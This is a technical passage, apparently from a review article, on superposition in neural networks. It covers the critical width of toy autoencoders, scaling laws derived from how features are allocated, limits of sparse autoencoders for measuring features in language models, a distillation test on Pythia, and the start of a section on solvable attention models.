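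A larger n does not remove the disagreement either. The simple formula gives m*/n = p log(1/p), which does not depend on n. For p = 0.045 this is about 0.14, so features should be dropped in a small but definite part of the range that Cowsik and colleagues studied. The two papers agree outside this region, and their losses scale in the same way. Within it, the two solutions can have such similar losses that matching loss curves are a weak test of symmetry.

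Short training is a possible explanation. Cowsik and colleagues stopped training as soon as the average loss over 100 batches was no lower than over the previous 100. Random starting weights treat all features alike, and a network that stops on a plateau may not have had time to learn to treat them differently. Their smallest networks, with 128 features, had very uneven diagonal entries, mainly where p and m/n were both small, and dropped features would produce the same unevenness. They suspected that the small size was the cause, and the unevenness did fade in larger networks, which the theory of dropped features doesn't explain.

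The disagreement is only partly resolved. Below the critical width, the calculation gives a lower loss for dropping features, but it does not explain why the large untied networks looked symmetric. Guo and colleagues describe the symmetry as an assumption of the earlier work and do not discuss the measurements behind it. Training large untied networks below the critical width for 30,000 steps or more would be a direct test.

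### Results with proofs

Both analyses rely on treating interference as normal noise. Two mathematical papers from 2026 avoid this approximation, but each changes the problem.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on the lowest possible loss of a network with tied weights, no bias, and an odd power t^q, such as t^3, in place of the ReLU. The features are independent and equally important, with strengths that are as likely to be negative as positive. A power with q above 1 suppresses interference because it shrinks small readouts far more than large ones.

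They measured how far the total loss falls below that of a network that outputs only zeros. Without superposition, the largest possible reduction is of order pm, because only m features have an arrow. With superposition, it is of order pmᵠ if n exceeds mᵠ and p is at most 1/mᵠ. With t³ and ten dimensions, this means about 1,000 features instead of ten, apart from constant factors. The condition on p is strict because it allows, on average, at most one of those mᵠ features to be active at a time. For less sparse inputs, the upper and lower bounds no longer match, and numerical tests with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions did not show which bound was closer to the true value.

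The proof uses weights built from finite fields, whose overlaps are all at most of order 1/√m. The two mathematicians doubt that gradient descent would find such structured weights. The Persian rug suggests that this structure may be unnecessary, since trained networks matched that loss with weights that looked random.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, kept the ReLU and the bias but took the weights as given instead of minimising a loss. They restricted features to the values 0 and 1 and asked when some bias makes exactly the right outputs positive. If features are active at random, and the arrows have length 1 and form a tight frame with small overlaps, such a bias exists with high probability for up to about m/log n active features. This limit has nearly the same form as the critical width, although the two concern different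 questions.

If the network must succeed for every possible set of active features, the limit falls to about √m. For example, 50 features can be placed in 25 dimensions so that every pair of arrows overlaps by 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, an inactive feature's readout is at most 3/7 and an active feature's is at least 5/7, so a bias between them always works. With four active features, both readouts can equal 4/7, and some sets fail. Many larger sets still succeed, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues show one with six active features.

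The guarantees for random sets are conservative. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with the smallest overlaps possible, the theorem gives a 90% chance of getting every output right only if at most about five features are active on average. The networks of Guo and colleagues represented all 10,000 features in 350 dimensions with 50 active, but only their average error had to be low, so they could get some features wrong on any given input.

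## Scaling laws derived from optimal feature allocation

Above the critical width, the loss Guo and colleagues derived for the toy autoencoder halves whenever the width doubles. The loss of large language models also falls predictably with size, and several researchers have tried to derive this trend from how a network allocates its limited capacity.

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula for such a fall. Its simplest form is

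L = L∞ + c·N^(−β)

where N measures size (parameters, dimensions or training examples), L∞ is the loss that remains at any size, c is a coefficient and β is the exponent. In a power law, multiplying N by a fixed factor always divides the reducible part, L − L∞, by another fixed factor. With β = 1/3, it takes eight times the size to halve the reducible loss. With β = 1, it takes twice the size.

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but many other curves look nearly straight over a short range. A derivation of a scaling law should therefore show why the loss falls as a power law, what determines the exponent, and which properties of the data and the model both results depend on.

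### Keeping the most frequent features

Suppose that a network has room for m features, reproduces those perfectly and ignores the rest. If all features matter equally when active, it does best to keep the m most frequent ones. The loss is then the total frequency of the others, times the average square of an active feature's strength v:

L = ⟨v²⟩ Σᵢ>ₘ pᵢ

Now let the frequency fall with rank as pᵢ = C·i^(−α). Word frequencies roughly follow such a rule, known as Zipf's law, with α near 1. For α above 1, an integral approximates the sum:

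Σᵢ>ₘ C·i^(−α) ≈ ∫ₘ^∞ C·x^(−α) dx = C·m^(−(α − 1)) / (α − 1)

The loss therefore falls as a power law in m with exponent α − 1. For α = 1.5 and frequencies that add up to 1, C is about 0.38 and the ignored features have a total frequency of about 0.77/√m. This total is 0.077 for m = 100, 0.038 for m = 400 and 0.0077 for m = 10,000, so halving the loss takes four times as many dimensions.

This result needs α above 1. At α = 1, the frequencies fall so slowly that, out of 10,000 features, a network that keeps 100 misses about half of the total frequency, and one that keeps 1,000 misses about a quarter. The number of features must also be much larger than m. With α = 1.5 and 10,000 features, going from 100 to 1,000 dimensions divides the loss by 4.2, instead of the 3.2 expected with unlimited features, because there are no ignored features beyond rank 10,000 to add to the loss. If the frequencies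 fall exponentially with rank, the loss falls exponentially with m.

Keeping m features without overlap is optimal for a linear network but not for one with a ReLU. Guo and colleagues showed that if features are sparse and independent, storing one more feature opposite an existing one always lowers the loss. In the example with α = 1.5, storing feature 101 opposite feature 100 adds interference equal to about 0.04% of the error it removes.

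This correction still leaves the exponent at 0.5. If every dimension holds an antipodal pair, the network represents 2m features instead of m, which lowers the loss by about 29% at every width, as long as frequent features share dimensions with rare ones. When a network represents r features, the ones it leaves out have a total frequency proportional to r^(−(α − 1)), so the exponent in m changes only if r grows faster than linearly with m.

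### What earlier accounts optimise

Similar sums over missing features appear in older theories, but these differ in what limits the model and in what they optimise.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, puts no limit on the size of the model. Each example has a single feature that determines its label. The learner stores every example in a table and fails only on features it has not seen before. After D examples, the expected error is

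Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^D

A feature is probably in the table if its frequency exceeds 1/D, as it does for roughly the first D^(1/α) features. Substituting this number for r gives an error proportional to D^(−(α − 1)/α), or D^(−1/3) for α = 1.5. The learner learns frequent features first only because they appear first, not because it allocates anything.

Hutter also found that exponentially falling frequencies still lead to a power law in data size, with exponent 1. We can therefore learn more about the data from a power law's exponent than from its existence. Models with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically give exponents of 1/2 or 1, depending on the loss. Since the exponents measured for large networks were smaller, Hutter conjectured that explaining them requires data of unbounded complexity.

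In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied a similar argument to model size. They assume that prediction depends on discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, which a network either has or lacks. In their model, the frequencies at which quanta are used follow a power law, every quantum takes the same number of parameters, and an optimally trained network learns the most useful quanta first. The number of quanta learned is then proportional to the number of parameters N, so the reducible loss falls as N^(−(α − 1)). If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of relevant examples, the exponent in data size is (α − 1)/α, as in Hutter's model.

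In this account, the optimum determines only which quanta the network learns. The account assumes that each quantum takes the same amount of capacity, whereas a loss-optimal analysis of capacity would have to derive how much each one gets.

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network received 100 random bits and had to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was even or odd. The frequency of the i-th most common subtask was proportional to i^(−1.4). As networks grew or received more data, they learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly because it combined many such steps. The results were noisier for network size than for data size, possibly because the starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned. A network that learns a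 rare subtask instead of a common one has not allocated its parameters optimally.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives the power law of the quanta from a model of the data instead of assuming it. In this account, networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, which fits Michaud and colleagues' observation that language models improve on most tokens at several model sizes rather than just one.

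*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) solves for an optimum, but only for the last step of the model. The input passes through fixed, random nonlinear features, and training fits a linear readout whose best weights have an exact formula. The variances of the data along its hidden directions follow a power law. The test loss also follows a power law, with exponent α − 1, where α now denotes the exponent for the variances. The scaling law breaks down once the model has more random features, or more training examples, than the data have hidden directions.

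| Account | What limits the model | What is optimal | Exponent for α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of seen examples | Number of examples | Nothing | 1/3 in data |
| Quantization model | Parameters or examples | Which quanta to learn | 1/2 in parameters, 1/3 in data |
| Regression on random features | Random features or examples | Readout weights | 1/2 in random features |

All of these exponents depend on α, so predicting the exponent for a language model requires measuring how the frequencies or variances fall in real text.

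### When every feature has an arrow

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived a scaling exponent that hardly depends on feature frequencies in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained toy autoencoders on 1,000 or 10,240 features, usually with an average of one active feature per input. They call superposition weak if the model represents only about m features, where m is its hidden dimension, and strong if it represents all of them.

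In networks with weak superposition, the loss closely matched the total frequency of the unrepresented features. In the nine settings nearest to the ideal of m perpendicular vectors, the exponent was close to α − 1. When frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss was not a power law.

In the networks with strong superposition, the loss was lower and close to a power law for all three kinds of data. The exponent was 1.01 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 for frequencies proportional to i^(−1.2), and 0.89 for linearly falling ones. For the data with α = 1.2, the formulas predict that making the network ten times wider would divide the loss by 1.6 under weak superposition and by 10 under strong superposition.

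The exponent of 1 comes from the geometry of the arrows:

1. The squared components of an arrow of length 1 along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m.
2. If many more than m arrows spread evenly over all directions, the squared overlap between two of them is therefore also about 1/m on average.
3. An active feature j of strength v adds v(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) to the readout of every other feature i. The average square of this interference is v²/m.
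4. The best bias, and the amount by which it weakens active features, are proportional to the typical size of the interference, 1/√m, so all the squared errors are proportional to 1/m.
5. If feature j alone is active, the loss is then about k/m, where k doesn't depend on m or j. Averaging over the features gives

L ≈ Σⱼ pⱼ·k/m = Ēk/m

In this approximation, the loss depends on the feature frequencies only through their sum Ē, the mean number of active features. Liu and colleagues also found that the loss was roughly proportional to Ē, up to an Ē of about 7.5. Guo and colleagues derived nearly quadratic growth for inputs with many active features, whose interference adds up, but the exponent in m is still 1.

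This argument doesn't require optimally arranged feature vectors, so a network can have the predicted exponent without them. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, random directions have a mean squared overlap of 0.0100, compared with 0.0090 for the best possible arrangement. Guo and colleagues trained a version of the model with frozen random directions, adjusting only one length and one bias shared by all features. As width increased, its loss followed the same trend as that of fully trained networks.

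Whether training reaches the optimum matters much more under weak superposition, where the exponent depends on the network representing the most frequent features. With α = 1.5 and 10,000 features, a network that represents the 100 most frequent ones leaves out about 7% of the total frequency. A network that represented 100 random features would leave out 99% on average, and its loss would fall linearly with m instead of as a power law.

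### A different exponent for steep frequencies

Under strong superposition, the exponent stayed near 1 only up to an α of about 1.5. Beyond that it rose, and Liu and colleagues summarised their measurements by the rule

exponent ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

At α = 2, for example, doubling the width would divide the loss by four.

They explain the second expression by a limit on how many arrows can have equal overlaps. In m dimensions, at most m(m + 1)/2 arrows can all overlap equally. They suggest that the m²/2 most frequent features come close to such an arrangement, and that the network squeezes the others into a small region, where they overlap strongly at any width. In the worst case, the squeezed features contribute a loss proportional to their total frequency,

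(m²/2)^(−(α − 1)) ∝ m^(−2(α − 1))

The trained networks partly fit this picture. The number of features with arrows longer than 1 was far above m and close to m²/2, and the remaining features had larger overlaps.

But the explanation does not easily account for the "max" in the rule. If the loss is the sum of a term proportional to 1/m and one proportional to m^(−2(α − 1)), the term that falls more slowly dominates in wide networks, so the exponent should be the smaller of the two. At α = 1.2, the second term falls only as m^(−0.4) and should eventually dominate, but the measured exponent was near 1. At α = 2, the 1/m term should dominate, but the measured exponent was well above 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that optimisation selects whichever term falls faster, but they describe the rule as an observation and acknowledge that they did not solve the model.

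The rule holds only if the sizes of the two terms depend on α and m. At low α, that is plausible because the limit applies only when all overlaps are exactly equal. The mean squared overlap can be about 1/m for any number of arrows, so rare features need not overlap strongly. At high α, a network can reduce the loss faster than 1/m by giving the few most frequent features smaller overlaps than average.

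An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this second possibility. They trained networks with 1,000 features and 50 to 150 dimensions, where m²/2 exceeds the number of features, so none had to be squeezed. For α above 1.5, the exponent still rose above 1, though it stayed below 2(α − 1). Squeezing therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Liu and colleagues call their own division of features into two groups oversimplified.

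### Is strong superposition the optimum?

Liu and colleagues did not leave it to the reconstruction loss to decide how many features had arrows. They controlled this with weight decay, which normally shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Positive weight decay produced weak superposition. For strong superposition they used a negative setting, which pulled every arrow towards length 1. The pull is equivalent to gradient descent on an additional penalty,

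(‖Wᵢ‖ − 1)²

Under this penalty, a feature can keep its arrow even if minimizing the reconstruction loss alone would remove it. Analysing only the reconstruction loss therefore violates the second premise of a loss-optimal analysis, that the network was trained on the loss being analysed. This is also true for the weak networks, because positive weight decay can remove arrows that would lower the reconstruction error. The strong networks had lower losses than the weak ones, so they were closer to the optimum of the plain reconstruction loss, but they may not have reached it.

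Training without weight decay would have resolved the question, but this was not tested. The smaller networks used ten evenly spaced weight decay values from −1 to 1, which do not include zero, and the larger ones used −1 and 0.1.

Guo and colleagues trained their networks without weight decay, and the networks above the critical width still represented every feature, so strong superposition can arise from the reconstruction loss alone. For 1,000 equally frequent features with one active on average, their simple formula gives a critical width of about 7. This is only a rough guide because the formula assumes many active features, but even the narrowest of the smaller networks in the 2025 experiments was above that estimate, with 10 dimensions. For nearly equal frequencies, the pull towards length 1 therefore probably had little effect on which features had arrows.

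That reasoning doesn't extend to feature frequencies that fall off steeply. At α = 2, weight decay kept the lengths of the feature vectors near 1, but without it the lengths varied continuously. The exponent 2(α − 1) comes from networks trained with weight decay, so it may not describe the optimum of the reconstruction loss alone.

### From reconstruction to prediction

Language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, instead of a squared error. Liu and colleagues argue that the same exponent holds for this loss. Suppose that the last hidden state points exactly along the arrow of the correct token. The probability of that token then depends on how much its arrow overlaps with those of all other tokens. When the overlaps are small, the leading width-dependent term of the loss is proportional to their squares, and so to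 1/m. In this calculation, the loss could fall towards zero as the arrows grew longer, so they assume that uncertainty in language, where several continuations are often possible, limits the arrows' length.

A language model has to compute its features as well as store them. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of Boolean tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. A derivation that covers only storage could therefore miss a large part of the loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed splitting the loss into a width term and a depth term, but they did not know the form of the depth term.

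Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fill this gap with a term proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. The idea is that layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out. The toy model behind it also allows a term proportional to 1/ℓ³, if the layers act as successive steps of one smooth process, and measurements on language models led them to choose 1/ℓ. The size-dependent loss is then

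c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

A transformer has roughly N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, the sum is lowest when

m/ℓ = c_m / (2c_ℓ)

so the best networks grow in width and depth together. Doubling both takes eight times the parameters and halves both terms, which gives a loss proportional to N^(−1/3). The optimum here is an allocation of parameters between width and depth, and it doesn't depend on which features the network represents.

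### Correlated features and rival mechanisms

The derivations from feature frequencies assume that features occur independently or one at a time, but correlations can change the result completely. In an extreme example from Guo and colleagues, all features are always active together at a fixed strength, and a single dimension can store any number of them. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) discusses data generated by several levels of nested rules. In the basic version, the error follows an S-shaped curve instead of a power law as the number of examples increases. The number of examples needed to reach the steep part of the curve grows exponentially with the number of levels.

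Even an exact match with the predicted exponent would not identify the mechanism. Keeping only the m most frequent features also gives an exponent of 1 when α = 2. Averaging gives an exponent of 1 too, because when many neurons perform the same task with independent errors, the squared error of their average is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Depth ℓ is another possible cause. Larger language models are usually both deeper and wider, so a loss proportional to 1/ℓ can look like one proportional to 1/m.

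The exponents near 1 that Liu and colleagues report for language models are therefore weak evidence that superposition causes them. A more informative test, which the toy networks pass, would be to train models on data with different values of α. If the models drop rare features, the exponent should change with α, but if they represent all features, it should stay near 1 as long as α is moderate.

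Theories from 2026 disagree about whether data determine the exponents at all. Liu and Gore argue that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and architectures, which affect only coefficients such as c_m and c_ℓ. Cagnetta, Raventós and others instead derive the exponent for dataset size from the statistics of language and predict a value between 0.14 and 0.19. According to Liu and Gore, this agrees with early training, while later training is closer to their own value of 1/3. (For training time, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, found an exponent near 1 in toy networks with superposition.)

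Liu and Gore suggest that each theory is right about a different stage of training. Early on, a model spreads its predictions over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions concentrate on a few tokens, and the exponent becomes fixed. They leave open what determines the boundary between the two regimes. Unless the boundary can be predicted, a researcher could attribute almost any measured exponent to either regime after the fact.

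## Measuring feature sparsity and importance in language models

The toy models predict a network's weights from a few properties of its features. To test such a prediction on a language model, a researcher has to know the same properties for that model:

- which features there are, and so their number n
- how often each feature is active, how strongly, and together with which others
- how much an error on each feature raises the loss
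- the directions of the features, and so their overlaps

In a toy model, the researcher chooses everything on this list except the directions, which are the columns of W. The researcher has no such list for a language model and can record its hidden state h at every token, but many different sets of directions and strengths add up to the same hidden states. As Shi and colleagues note, the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them. Importance is even harder to estimate because the training loss measures errors in predicting the next token and has no separate term for a feature such as "this text is in French", which affects the prediction only through later layers.

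### Tokens as features

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing features they could count. The output layer of a language model is a matrix with one row for each token (a word or a piece of one) in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of that token's row with the final hidden state. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row as the vector that represents it. The number of features n is the size of the vocabulary, typically more than 50,000, while the number of dimensions m is at most a few thousand.

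Token frequencies were counted in samples of a million tokens from four text collections, each split into tokens in four ways. In all 16 combinations, frequency fell with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent α close to 1.

They then examined open models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters. Every token had a row of nonzero length, and the average length hardly depended on m. The mean squared overlap between rows, after scaling them to length 1, fell roughly as 1/m, but the points were so scattered that the team fitted no line to them. Finally, they fitted the models' losses on the four text collections with

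L = C/m^β + L₀

The fit had 18 parameters, consisting of a separate constant L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, plus C and β, which were the same for all. The fitted width exponent β was 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew with width m as m^2.52, so multiplying the published exponent for the number of parameters, 0.35, by 2.52 gave a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

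The token frequencies help to show that dropping rare tokens cannot explain this exponent. Suppose that the output layer kept only the m most frequent of 50,000 tokens, with α = 1. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would then reduce the total frequency of the ignored tokens only from 34% to 28%, whereas the fitted exponent implies that doubling the width nearly halves C/m^β.

The overlaps are weaker evidence. A mean squared overlap of about 1/m shows that the rows are not concentrated in a few directions, but the random rows of an untrained matrix would have about the same value.

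The nonzero rows also mean less than they would in a toy autoencoder, where a feature with a row of zeros gets a constant output. In a language model, a token with a row of zeros scores 0 in every context, which can give it a noticeable probability even where it makes no sense. Its row has to point away from the hidden states of those contexts to keep its probability low there. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why language models represent every token without the special weight decay used in their toy models.

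These measurements also do not identify the mechanism in the rest of the network. The features inside a language model are not tokens, and the fitted loss includes errors from all the transformer layers, which Liu and colleagues did not model. The exponent of 0.91 does not isolate the effect of width because, judging by the growth in parameters, a model with twice the width also has about 1.4 times as many layers.

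### Estimating features from hidden states

For features other than tokens, the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It turns the hidden state h into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and reconstructs h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b),  h′ = W_dec z

The entries of z are called latents. Each latent has a direction, a column of W_dec, and these directions form a dictionary. Training minimises the error in h′ while keeping z sparse, either by penalising the sum of the latents or by setting all but the k largest to zero.

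If each latent corresponds to one feature, the share of tokens on which a latent is active estimates p. The average number of latents active on a token, known as L0, estimates the mean number of active features Ē. The angles between the latents' directions estimate the overlaps between features.

The estimate of n depends on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary has latents only for common concepts, and rarer concepts require larger ones. A sparse autoencoder can also split one feature into several latents. The number of latents is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number of features.

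Researchers can measure a latent's importance by ablation, which means setting the latent to zero, running the rest of the network and seeing how much the loss rises. Attribution is an approximation that takes less compute. It multiplies the latent's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. One backward pass gives this estimate for every latent, but the estimate is reliable only if removing the latent is a small change.

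Neither method directly measures the toy model's importance Iᵢ. In the toy model, setting the output for a perfectly reconstructed feature to zero raises the loss by Iᵢ times the average of xᵢ². A feature with importance 100 that is active on one input in 1,000 therefore has the same average effect as a feature with importance 1 that is active on one input in ten, if both are equally strong when active. Dividing the effect by the latent's average squared activation would separate importance from frequency, but only if the loss grows with the square of the error, which may not be true after later layers have processed that error.

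Ablation also shows that a latent with the right direction can fail to detect its feature. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on a toy autoencoder that represented 22 features in eight dimensions, and counted a feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with some latent's direction. In a well-trained sparse autoencoder, 2 of 22 recovered features had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present, so ablating the latent had no effect. In a poorly trained one, this was true of 17 of 22.

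One cause is antipodal pairs, which are two features that point in opposite directions. A latent along the first feature matches both perfectly if the sign is ignored, but it fires only for the first. Someone who assigned this latent to the second feature would measure that feature's importance as zero. Bal also checked a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Only 7 of 83 hand-written concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired for its concept.

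### Interference weights

Overlapping directions also make it hard to tell which connections between features are useful to a network. In the toy autoencoder, entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the weight from feature j to the readout of feature i. In a language model, multiplying the matrices on the path between two features in different layers gives a similar weight. But because the directions overlap, many of these weights are nonzero even where a connection isn't useful.

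*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights and considers two definitions. The first compares each weight with the value it would have without superposition. The second sets each weight to zero and counts it as real if the loss clearly increases.

Researchers trained a toy autoencoder with 100 features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.02 twice, from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights of one network were unrelated to those of the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly between the networks, while the interference weights still did not. Comparing runs this way can separate structure that the loss determines from accidents of the starting weights. The plots also resembled earlier ones from a one-layer language model, which suggests language models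 have interference weights too.

The size of a weight does not show whether it is real or interference. Olah and colleagues built a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, that had to compute random connections between features. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size. Ablating each weight would tell them apart, but n features have n² weights between them, so even ten million features would require 10¹⁴ ablations. Anthropic's dictionaries had tens of millions of features in 2025, and the team worried that it would eventually need billions.

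The team therefore tried measures that take less computation, such as a weight's average attribution or how often it has an effect. These missed many real weights but looked more promising when judged by the share of the total effect on the loss that they captured. Olah and colleagues describe all of this work as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

### When the tool assumes what it measures

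A sparse autoencoder cannot provide an independent estimate of sparsity, because the researcher chooses L0, either directly through k or indirectly through the penalty. A wrong choice also produces wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* with 50 known, perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. A sparse autoencoder found every feature when L0 was set to 11, but when L0 was set to 5, every latent mixed features that tended to occur together.

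The mixed latents had a lower loss than the true directions, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88 under the same limit of 5, so more training would not have helped. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. In a smaller test with five features, they started at the true dictionary and set L0 to 1.8 instead of the correct 2, and training moved the latents away from the true dictionary.

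One proposed way to choose L0 is to train sparse autoencoders with several values and compare the average absolute cosine between their latent directions. In the toy models tested, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were best at detecting known concepts near that value. Many published sparse autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so they may be mixing features. However, anyone who chooses L0 to make the cosines small cannot then use the small cosines as evidence about the network.

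Even the right number of latents with the right directions can give the wrong activations. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived a closed-form optimum for sparse autoencoders without biases or a sparsity penalty, assuming that the features form antipodal pairs or polygons. At this optimum, the latent directions are the true feature directions and the latents are

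z = ReLU(WᵀWx)

The latents are the output of a toy autoencoder without a bias, so they contain the same interference between features. In one example, three features form a triangle and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, so a researcher would count one active feature instead of three. The optimum recovers the features fully only if they are so sparse that almost no input has two active at once.

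The closed form does not carry over to the large dictionaries used in practice. With at least twice as many latents as dimensions, a sparse autoencoder of this kind can reconstruct every hidden state exactly, whatever the features are, by placing its latents in opposite pairs along any set of perpendicular axes. In the triangle example, four latents are enough to do this, while the true directions leave an error and so are no longer optimal. Reconstruction alone therefore cannot identify the features of a language model. Identifying them depends on the sparsity requirement, so setting it wrongly is more serious.

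A sparsity penalty does not guarantee that an autoencoder finds the true features either. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 sparse autoencoders on 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Their reconstructions were almost perfect, but none recovered all the features. Even in the best of ten settings, only 3.6% of the features had a closely matching latent of their own. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method gave the same result.

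The latents were also active 10 to 28 times as often as the features. In the setting with independent features, an average of eight features were active, compared with about 123 of the 256 latents. Plascencia counted any activation above 10⁻⁸, so a higher threshold would give a lower number. An error of this size can reverse a prediction. The simple formula for the critical width, Ē log(n/Ē), gives 28 dimensions for eight active features and 90 for 123 active latents. The layer has 64 dimensions, so the measured value wrongly places it below the critical width.

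The usual evaluations may not reveal such errors. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and others in which sparse autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### The critical width of a language model

Guo and colleagues derived the critical width m*, above which a toy autoencoder represents every feature, by balancing the cost of interference against the cost of dropping a feature. To apply their formula to a language model, suppose that it has a million features, of which 100 are active at a time:

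m* ≈ 100 × log(1,000,000/100) ≈ 920 dimensions

Both inputs are guesses, but they do not matter equally:

| Number of features | Active at a time | Critical width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 495 |
| 1 million | 100 | 921 |
| 1 million | 200 | 1,703 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1,612 |

The critical width depends mostly on L0, the number of active features, which the researcher sets. Doubling L0 changes the critical width more than multiplying the total number of features by a thousand. Raising L0 from 50 to 200 changes it by more than a factor of three.

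The formula also leaves out a constant factor that depends on how much the strengths of active features vary, and nobody has measured that variation in a language model. In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, the true critical width was about a third larger than the formula's value. The same discrepancy would raise the value here from 920 to about 1,200, and uneven feature frequencies would raise it further.

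### A test on Pythia

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) measured these inputs in a language model and compared a prediction with trained networks. Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. Of the 32,768 latents in a sparse autoencoder for its twelfth layer, 28,665 were ever meaningfully active, with 218 active at a time. The formula gives a critical width of 1,065 if the unknown constant is set to 1.

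All the measurements come from one dictionary size and one sparsity penalty, so the measured number of features could not have exceeded 32,768, whatever the true number is. For the eighth layer, the paper reports an L0 of about 7,400 in the text but 235 in a table. The table's value gives a critical width of 1,147, while the text's value would give about 10,600.

Sarkar and Deka assumed that a student keeps the most important features and drops the rest, with the number it keeps proportional to its width. They measured importance by a latent's average squared activation, which shows how strongly it fires and not how much the teacher's loss depends on it. The predicted error is the total importance of the dropped features, without any interference between those the student keeps. They then trained five students with the teacher's depth:

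| Student width | Features kept (predicted) | Predicted error | Measured loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The loss fell with width, as predicted, but almost any theory predicts that larger students do better. The predicted error and measured loss have different units, so Sarkar and Deka fitted the loss as 8.97 times the error plus 0.623. The R² of 0.993 is less impressive than it sounds because the fit has two free parameters and only five points. A straight line in 1/m, which needs no feature measurements, gives an R² of about 0.98.

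The widest student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could reach zero loss by copying the teacher's weights. Its loss of 0.586 must therefore come from training that did not reach the optimum. Sarkar and Deka treat this amount as a baseline that does not depend on width, but the shortfall may vary with width, and the baseline makes up 44% of the narrowest student's loss.

The experiment also cannot locate the critical width, because all five students are narrower than the predicted 1,065 dimensions. As Guo and colleagues say, the results are consistent with their theory, but detecting a change at the critical width would require students on both sides of it.

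To look for signs of dropped features, Sarkar and Deka trained simple classifiers to detect six concepts, such as French, computer code and legal text, from the hidden states of the teacher and three of the students. Even the student with 128 dimensions, which should have lost 88% of the features, did about as well as the teacher. Sarkar and Deka's explanation is that the concepts are broad and each involves hundreds of latents, so enough of them survive. They have not yet tested whether the students lose the individual latents that they should lose according to the theory.

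## Exact solutions for small attention models

The toy autoencoder handles one vector at a time, but a language model also has to combine information from different positions in a text. Attention layers do this, and researchers have worked out which weights minimize the loss for several small attention models. These weights are often simple, but training does not always reach them.

Suppose that the vectors x₁, …, x_L represent the L tokens of a text. An attention layer multiplies each vector by three weight matrices, which give a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. Its output at position i is a weighted average of the values:

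yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√h) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√h)

h is the number of entries in a query. The fraction, called the softmax, turns the scores qᵢ·kⱼ into positive weights that add up to 1, so position i draws mostly on tokens whose keys match its query. Solving such a layer means finding the query, key and value weights with the lowest loss on a task whose data distribution is known. Ahn and colleagues showed in 2023, for example, that the best weights for in-context regression make a simplified layer perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

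### Position or content

An attention layer can weight tokens by their position in the sequence or by their content. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, worked out which of the two minimises the training loss. (This is a different group from the one that analysed sparse autoencoders.)

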